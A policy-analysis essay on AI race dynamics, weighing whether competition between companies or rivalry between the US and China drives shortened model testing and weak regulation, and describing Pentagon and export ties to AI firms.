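The 20% and the 8 weeks are invented, but the leads roughly match measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top place for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In September 2026, Epoch AI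 gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The highest score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a 2-point gap also equals about seven weeks of progress.

The 17 weeks correspond to how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier study. This is a rough guide to the foreign lead because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, don't have published parameters.

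Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That comparison includes models only up to December 2025. In Epoch's later scores, Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May 2026, scored 153.2, almost the same as the 153.4 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. That is a lag of six months, although the uncertainty around each score is several points wide.

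Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old at the time. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the gap with the U.S. had shrunk to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests, and American companies have released stronger models since.

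The example's results depend heavily on these estimates. With a foreign lead of 26 weeks, a domestic rule adds 19 weeks and can lower the accident risk to 2.1%. With a foreign lead of 7 weeks, the rule adds no time, and the risk stays at 10.9% unless China's developers also wait.

### Why the length of a lead is hard to measure

A model's time at the top is an imperfect measure of its company's lead, because a newer model from the same company can replace it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and the newer model scored higher. Since the older model's time at the top can end this way before any competitor catches up, the median of seven weeks may understate how far ahead the leading company is. It can also overstate the lead, since a rival could be only one point behind for all seven weeks.

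The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on the method. Edwards and Emberson got four months by looking back to when the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model now. They also report an average gap of 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be about seven months. In the example, the choice of method changes the accident risk by a factor of three, from 4.6% after 17 weeks of testing to 1.5% after seven months (about 30 weeks).

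Researchers also measure the gap from release dates, but companies release models at different stages. The online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* first estimates from release dates that Kimi K2.6 was less than two months behind Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate rises to about six months after allowing for Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic already had internally in February. If an American company became more cautious and tested its models for longer before release, the measurement error would grow and China would appear to be catching up.

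A company can also be further ahead in one ability than in another. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with the four months it had found in general. Other measures don't express the gap in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% on leading tests in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. To work out how many weeks of testing 6% would allow, we would need to know how fast Chinese developers were improving.

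### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), suggests that a longer lead is not always safer in a race between states, although it is in the example with weeks of testing. The paper analyses two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

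A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −*e*. Since *e* is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A state that is behind waits if it has little enmity or if its inferior technology gives it almost no chance of winning. But if it badly wants to win and has a fair chance, it may deploy technology it doesn't understand well. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from technology it understood better, so a close race can be safer than an unequal one.

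The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has no comparable effect because its teams can't wait and learn. When all capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over its rival and on enmity, and a closer race is more dangerous.

American chip controls could therefore make the race safer, by leaving China so far behind that its government stops trying to win, or more dangerous, by leaving it just far enough behind to gamble. The measured gap of weeks or months looks more like the dangerous case, if Beijing thinks the contest is decisive and minds losing it very much. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity is a better policy than helping the laggard catch up, because in their model reducing enmity never increases the risk of disaster.

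Safety research can backfire in the same model. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state needs to deploy it before mastering the technology. Below about 17%, both always deploy it before then. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk, because both governments would now deploy the powerful version early. The effect is weaker when enmity is high, because hostile states may deploy that version anyway, in which case making it safer reduces the risk.

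The players in this game are states, and the draft doesn't cover how a state gets its companies to wait. When the game is extended to three players, the safest arrangement at intermediate levels of enmity can be two leaders and one laggard, which resembles two American companies ahead of a Chinese one. But all three players are equally hostile to each other, so the result can't show what a domestic law would change.

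### Companies that play governments against each other

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) combines a game between companies and regulators with a contest between countries. The model has steps and outcomes but no numerical payoffs, so it shows what the players can do but not how often they will do it.

A government first decides whether to regulate a technology inside its borders. If it does, companies comply, leave the market, or use regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still serving customers in the original one. Google did this with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and showing the results to European readers. If too many companies do the same, the government can extend its rules to conduct abroad that affects its own market.

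Competition between countries gives companies more power over this process. A country with loose rules gains jobs and exports from companies that move there, while other countries bear some of the harm. Companies can offer a government those gains in return for weaker rules, which Lancieri and colleagues treat as a form of regulatory capture. They cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and then had more reason to keep them happy. Companies can also get weaker rules without moving, by warning that their country will lose the race. Lancieri and colleagues say American technology companies used this argument in 2024 to persuade California's governor to veto an AI safety bill.

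In the game with fines, a company that persuades its government of this changes what the government believes about the payoffs. A governor who thought fining alone was worth 2.5 might come to think it was worth 1. The international rivalry is then real, but the governor's view of how much it matters comes from a company with a commercial interest.

The full game can end in four ways. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. One large market's rules may spread because companies prefer to make a single product, as when Apple put the charging port that European law requires on iPhones everywhere. Finally, each country may insist on its own rules even if that makes products worse. Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly this last outcome for AI, with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, because governments treat AI as a matter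 of national security. They think broad agreement would need something like an international consensus that AI threatens humanity.

Their evidence fits rules on privacy and copyright better than a race to build dangerous models. A company can avoid European copyright law by training a model outside Europe, but training it elsewhere wouldn't protect Europe from a disaster that spread across borders. Governments might therefore care more about what foreign companies do, and tolerate less evasion, than they do with copyright.

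### What the models leave out

In the game with fines, companies can't relocate. Suppose a company can move its training to a country without a fine and keep selling at home. Before subtracting the cost of moving, a company that moves and races gets 4 instead of 3 if its competitor stays and is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its competitor also moves. Moving is dominant if it costs less than 1. Both companies would then move, and both would end up worse off than if the government had never imposed the fine. A government can prevent this by fining any company that sells in its market, wherever it trains, but only if the market is too valuable to abandon.

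Spillovers are a larger omission in the example with weeks of testing, which counts only the front-runner's accidents. A domestic rule looks much less effective when the foreign rival's accident would hurt the same people. Suppose the rival releases its model without testing it, at a 20% risk of an accident, and that the two companies' risks are independent. If the front-runner tests for 7 weeks, the chance of at least one accident is 28.7%. A domestic rule that extends the front-runner's testing to 17 weeks lowers this only to 23.7%. If both companies tested for a year, it would be 0.4%.

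Capabilities also spread. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that defenders have a short time to prepare before open-weight models offer today's best cyber capabilities without the same safeguards. A closed model's developer can refuse dangerous requests or suspend an account, but it has no such control over an equally capable model that someone else has published. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this spread because only the winner's safety matters in its model.

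Theft can end a lead before the rival is able to build a comparable model itself. A report by the German broadcaster DW describes China as just a few months behind and raises accusations of intellectual property theft. If spies copied the front-runner's model in the seventh week of a 17-week lead, the front-runner would have no more time than if it had started with a 7-week lead. A developer that expects theft has a reason to release early, so better security could allow more time for testing even if it didn't make the model more capable.

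Finally, a lead may shrink by more than a week for each week the developer waits, because engineers change jobs, researchers publish, and rivals learn from products already on sale. If it shrank by a week and a half each week, a 17-week lead would last about 11 weeks, and the accident risk would be 7.5% instead of 4.6%. The developer also needs time to test its next model. If it spent all 17 weeks testing one model and then had to release the next without testing, the chance of an accident with at least one of them would be about 24%. Dividing the time equally would reduce it to 18%.

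## Evidence on which level drives racing

If competition between American companies causes most of the racing, developers should cut their testing when another American company gets ahead, and most of the funding should come from private investors. If rivalry between the United States and China causes it, developers should speed up after government programmes and Chinese advances, and much of the funding should come from governments. The exceptions in companies' safety policies should also differ. A company that fears losing customers would want to relax its rules in response to any competitor, while one that fears China would want to relax them in response to a hostile state.

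The two rivalries could also have different effects. Rivalry between companies might make them move fast, while rivalry between states makes governments reluctant to slow the companies down. Companies would then behave just as the first explanation predicts, and the rivalry with China would affect legislation rather than companies' testing schedules.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Governments declared their rivalry before companies did. China published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, President Trump started an American AI Initiative in February 2019, and President Biden imposed his main chip controls on 7 October 2022. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but largely kept it from the public, partly because false or offensive answers could damage the company's reputation.

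OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, according to the New York Times, Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described internal plans to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

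A competitor's product led Google to bring its chatbot to market in about ten weeks, after five years of declared competition between governments had not. This is good evidence that rivalry between companies drives the race, because Google changed how much risk it would take as well as its schedule.

That evidence covers only how the race began, though, and governments have done much more since. In January 2025 Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, the plan has only three substantive references to China, although the assumption that AI is a race runs throughout it. The race was already two years old by then, so programmes like these can't have started it, but they might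 keep it going.

### Launch dates and testing times

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. The timing is weaker evidence of racing than it seems. If two companies each launch 12 products a year, on random days out of 250 working days, they should share a launch day about 0.6 times a year (12 × 12 / 250). Five such companies make ten pairs, so we should expect about six shared launches a year even if the companies ignore each other's schedules. And if a company does bring a finished model forward by a day to spoil a competitor's publicity, it gives up very little caution.

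Testing times are better evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into a week and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors.

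These reports come from unnamed people and concern one company. Automation may also explain part of the change. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and a good automated test can be faster without being less thorough. But automation doesn't explain why a launch date would come before the test results.

OpenAI reacted to Google again at the end of 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and about two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red", telling staff to put off advertising and other projects and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This shows that Altman was focused on Google, but not whether OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less than it otherwise would have.

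### The DeepSeek shock

The best chance to see a foreign rival's effect came in January 2025. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the release of the Chinese model R1 had made him hurry, but it is harder to tell what he hurried. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would arrive in a couple of weeks. OpenAI launched Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February, and published the safety report only on 25 February, when it opened the product to more users. This looks like haste, but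 Google had launched a similar product, also called Deep Research, in December, so an American rival had also given OpenAI reason to hurry.

However, American companies can slow down under Chinese pressure, at least when a mistake would be permanent, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model. Chinese companies were especially strong in open-weight models, so they pressed OpenAI hardest on this product. Altman nevertheless postponed it in June 2025 and again in July. The second delay was for more safety tests and came in the same week that Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model. Altman said care was needed partly because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI published its model on 5 August.

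Some of that January's announcements were not responses to R1, despite their timing. OpenAI and its partners unveiled Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1 came out, but they had been preparing it for months. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the day of R1's release, as he had promised during his campaign.

Governments responded to DeepSeek's R1 mostly by trying to restrict the use of Chinese AI or slow its development. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and in April the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. None of these measures required American developers to do less testing.

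Even the genuine part of OpenAI's reaction may not be evidence for the state explanation. DeepSeek is a company, and Altman called it a competitor. An American company that loses customers to a cheap Chinese model would have the same commercial problem if the model were French. To show that rivalry between states made OpenAI hurry, we would need some sign that DeepSeek's nationality affected OpenAI's schedule.

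### Who pays for the speed

Most of the money in the AI race is private, at least in the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion on capital projects over five years. Even the lower figure comes to $800 billion a year, which is 80,000 times the $10 million budget he reports for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models.

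Governments that want to catch up have spent far less. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, lists a €20 billion European Commission programme for large AI computing centres and about €110 billion in investment pledges that President Macron announced in February 2025. Much of the French total came from foreign investors. Government money makes up a larger share in China. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with governments supplying up to 400 billion, more than half.

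The American companies say they are spending mainly to avoid falling behind. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, said in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. But private spending doesn't prove that the race is purely commercial. AI Now argues that the story of a race with China makes the leading companies look too strategically important to fail. Investors who expected the US government to rescue OpenAI would lend to it at lower interest rates, and some of the private spending would then depend on an implicit government guarantee.

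Spending also measures speed rather than caution. A company could spend a trillion dollars on data centres and still test every model for a year before releasing it.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how a competitor's behaviour might change their own precautions.

Anthropic has broadened the exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, in September 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In version 2.0, in October 2024, the exception applied if any leading developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards and would urge the US government to regulate. US regulation could stop a careless American developer but not a Chinese one, so this suggests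 that Anthropic was thinking at least partly of domestic competitors.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Anthropic kept it in version 3.4 in July. The company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, but it no longer promises this if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification is a collective action problem: catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible ones could take the lead.

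"All the leading developers" includes Chinese ones, but the American ones matter more for this clause. By the estimates used earlier, the front-runner is about seven weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor and about 17 weeks ahead of its nearest foreign one. If Anthropic were the front-runner, it would still lead by only seven weeks if every Chinese company vanished. Without its American competitors, it would lead by about 17 weeks, which might well count as significant.

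In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Under the revised framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, regardless of how close that developer is to OpenAI. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, admit the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

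OpenAI's policy doesn't distinguish between domestic and foreign developers either. A Chinese company could trigger this clause without being near the front of the race, just by publishing the parameters of a dangerous model, since users could then remove any safeguards. So could xAI, a domestic developer that competitors' researchers have criticised for publishing too little about safety. Neither policy supports the idea that China is the only competitor that matters.

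### The China argument against domestic rules

Companies and officials bring up China far more often when they argue about laws. Such arguments predate the present race. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes. The suggested answer to a question about breaking up Facebook was that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now found that the prospect of an AI arms race was also among the main arguments against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

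In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek and warned that the American lead was narrowing. It asked the government to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal officials. It also asked to keep the right to train on copyrighted material, and wrote that if American companies lost this right while Chinese developers used whatever data they liked, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google made similar requests. Anthropic cited the same rivalry to argue for stricter chip controls and more government testing of AI models, so companies that invoke the rivalry don't always ask for lighter regulation.

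Attempts to override state AI laws have had mixed success. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on such laws, led by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that the United States needed it to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous".

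In a legislative framework of March 2026, quoted by Niall Ferguson, the White House asked Congress to make sure that state laws did not conflict with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". It also said states should not regulate AI development, partly because of the foreign policy and security implications. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC proposed a statement on 1 July that federal rules could displace a law like Colorado's, but critics say the agency has no power to displace such laws.

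Not all the bills the White House opposed were strict. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, proposed a bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. White House officials wrote on 12 February that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". It had passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

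Trump has used the China argument even against a voluntary scheme. On 21 May 2026 he was due to sign an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for federal review before release, but he called off the signing at the last moment, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Politico attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Around the same time, WLRN (2026) pointed out that he was close to technology executives and generally favoured light regulation, which would be reason enough to hesitate even if China had no AI companies.

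He has repeated the argument since. In July he said he wanted "as little as possible" in the way of guardrails, because restrictions might hamper American companies competing with China (Subramanian, *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but 'as little as possible'*). In a September interview he said that President Xi was China's only guardrail (Yeni Şafak, *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). In a November interview with *60 Minutes* he said that he didn't "mind guardrails" but opposed any that would put the United States in "a deep second position" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

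China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, so he was wrong that it has no guardrails. He could reasonably have said that these rules do little to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, since they deal largely with content and social stability, but most American law does little to slow it either.

### Sincere and self-serving warnings

One way to judge whether people believe the China argument is to see whether they follow it when it costs them something.

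Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million by mid-2026. It says that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its backers would also profit from fewer rules, so the warning is weak evidence of what they believe. Nvidia draws nearly the opposite lesson from the rivalry with China. It argues that the United States should sell chips to China to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and it makes money from the sales.

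Two of Anthropic's actions are evidence that it holds its position sincerely. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which one of its executives estimated would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It also supported California's SB 53, which binds Anthropic. Its support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because those controls restrict Nvidia's sales and Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

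Trump's warnings about losing the race fit his policy on American rules better than his policy on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May his Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. If he thought a short delay for testing could lose the race, he should have worried at least as much about selling these chips. He may believe that selling them gives him leverage over Beijing, but that would mean he is willing to bargain over the race.

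Chinese models could be close behind even if everyone who says so benefits from saying it, but that self-interest is a reason for legislators to ask how many weeks a particular rule would delay a model. Utah's reports, for example, would have come after an incident, and it's hard to see how they could have delayed a model long enough for DeepSeek to overtake.

### Ferguson, AI Now and Ó hÉigeartaigh

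Niall Ferguson thinks there are "two barely controlled AI races", one between the leading companies and one between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather* and the two states to the nuclear rivals of the Cold War. He thinks the race between the states intensifies the one between the companies, so the companies would have less reason to act like Mafia families if Washington and Beijing competed less intensely.

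Ferguson gives little evidence for that link, and his best example suggests an effect in the opposite direction. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that found software flaws which had gone unnoticed for decades. Ferguson calls the programme a threat to Anthropic's competitors disguised as a precaution. But he thinks Mythos matters more to the superpowers, because Xi might now fear an American cyberattack and act first. If he is right, a move in the companies' race made the states' race more dangerous. Ferguson also wants the companies to make a separate binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, which suggests that he doesn't expect détente with China to calm their race by itself.

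AI Now treats the arms-race story as "a critical asset" for American AI companies, since it attracts government support and makes calls for accountability look like a danger to the nation. Earlier fights over privacy and antitrust strongly support this view, because opponents of quite different bills made the same argument. AI Now also concedes that the story has become a "double-edged sword". It has been used to justify export controls that cost Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle foreign sales. Companies fully in control of the story would hardly have allowed this.

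Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence doesn't show China in an all-out race for superintelligence, and that Americans who insist on such a race could provoke one and make cooperation harder. DeepSeek's founder has said that he is aiming for human-level AI, which gives the idea of a race some support, but one company's ambition is different from a national crash programme. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, rivalry with China could still affect American policy, because legislators who wrongly believe in a race may vote as they would if it were real.

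Others think Chinese competition is real and will decide the outcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a healthy lead so that it can slow down for safety when AI becomes most dangerous. Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026, when it urged Washington to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it's "game over" if the United States doesn't win.

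Even a two-year lead over China would do little for safety if OpenAI were only seven weeks ahead of Anthropic, unless someone made both companies wait. So people who are most worried about China have a good reason to want a domestic rule, provided the delay it imposes is shorter than the lead over China.

### Speed from companies, weaker brakes from states

The evidence fits fairly well with the view that competition between companies creates the pressure to hurry, while rivalry with China makes the US government reluctant to restrain them. Google accepted more risk because of ChatGPT, and the reports of shortened tests at OpenAI mostly involve American competitors. Officials cite China when they object to rules that might slow every company down. On this account, a change in the market could restore caution by removing the pressure to hurry, or better relations with China could restore it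 by making the US government willing to restrain its companies.

The claim about speed is easier to refute, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have records of how many days they tested each model and how many they had originally planned. If those records showed that testing shrank as much after R1 or Kimi K3 as after Gemini 3, foreign competitors would also be pushing the companies to move faster. If they showed that executives cut tests because an official wanted a model sooner, the state itself would be pushing them. Congress or the FTC could demand these records.

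The claim that rivalry with China holds back domestic regulation is less secure. The United States might have regulated AI lightly even without that rivalry. Congress has debated a general privacy law since about 2000 without passing one, and for much of that time hardly anyone in Washington feared Chinese technology companies. Lobbying, campaign money and a general dislike of regulation could explain much of the present inaction. The industry itself often argues on other grounds. The trade group CCIA, for example, says that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The 99 to 1 vote also shows that the China argument does not always persuade senators.

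Voters seem to reject it too. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans, and almost 80% of Trump's voters, said AI needed more regulation. If the rivalry does weaken regulation, it probably does so through a fairly small number of officials and donors.

The midterm elections of November 2026 set up a useful test. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. Trump said he was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* also reported. Chinese AI was no further behind American AI than in October. If binding safeguards follow while China stays as close as it is now, then American politics was holding them back more than China was.

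Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would originally have barred states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive and developers would face disclosure and audit requirements when they use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the beginning of December. If the bill fails because enough members with no other strong reason to oppose it say that it would help China, the case that rivalry with China weakens domestic regulation of AI companies will be much stronger than it is now. A failure caused by a dispute over state powers would have little to do with China.

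## How the United States government ties AI companies to national power

The administration resists regulating AI companies but works closely with them. It buys their models, helps them find land and electricity, promotes their products abroad and brings their executives into public service. These ties give officials some influence over the companies, but also reasons not to use it.

### What the Pentagon buys

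In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described the military's work with generative AI as mostly small projects and tests. Eight months later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military work. Each contract is worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025) and runs for two years, according to Bowden (2025).

The companies agreed to provide more than software, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet sued the government to obtain. All four companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, along with data for testing models on military tasks. In return, they give the Pentagon their best language models, comment on its AI strategy, forecast the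 risks of future models and take part in war games. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, also lets the company place engineers in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. It lists eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The Pentagon may put their products to any "lawful operational use". Anthropic is not on the list because it had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

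It is unclear what the companies earn from these agreements, because the Pentagon didn't disclose the payments and some formal contracts were still to come, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Reflection had not released a model, but it was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of $25 billion, and the Pentagon's approval may have been worth more to it than any sale. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* links the choice of Reflection and Nvidia, which both work on open models, to official concern about the spread of Chinese open models.

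The military has not gained as much as these announcements suggest. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, in its first five months, and ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But one official complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil couldn't yet run the official's own agents or work inside an email inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

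OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The surveillance clause that Tech Policy Press quotes is looser, forbidding "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and otherwise mostly requiring compliance with existing law. Much of its effect therefore depends on how the government's lawyers interpret that law.

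The government also sets conditions on the AI it buys. On 20 October 2026 a Pentagon procurement official, John Tenaglia, issued contract templates that require language models to be truthful and politically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Under the White House rules behind the templates, a company that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Officials could also use contracts to require months of safety testing, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 told them to put the newest models into use within 30 days of public release. This deadline leaves the Pentagon little time for its own tests and favours suppliers that release often, though it doesn't directly shorten developers' testing, most of which happens before release.

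### Land, electricity and Stargate

The $500 billion for Stargate was to come from OpenAI and its partners, including the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. People often take Stargate for a government programme because President Trump announced it at the White House. He offered help with electricity, having declared a national energy emergency the day before. By September 2025 the partners had announced sites that would need nearly seven gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

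In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts, and to offer them federal land. The order replaced one that President Biden had signed in his last week in office. Biden had also offered federal sites, but with conditions that Trump dropped. Biden wanted developers to supply new clean power, and he called for evaluations of the national security implications of models developed there.

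The federal government controls only some of what a data centre needs. Most data centres stand on private land, where local officials decide on zoning, states issue most of the environmental permits, and a utility has to connect the building to the grid. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked federal energy regulators to take a larger role in connecting large electricity users such as data centres, which would move some of that authority to Washington.

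### Selling American AI abroad

Another July 2025 order created a programme to export American AI as complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support with federal loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies still need export licences. The programme is close to Hobbes's plan for merchants to unite abroad and compete at home.

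The government hopes to gain foreign customers who depend on American technology. This dependence already lets Washington limit what a data centre in Malaysia may rent to a Chinese company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting rules. OpenAI and its partners were planning a branch of Stargate in Abu Dhabi with G42, so OpenAI needed Washington's permission even though the project was on Emirati land.

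### The Genesis Mission, Intel and the Army Reserve

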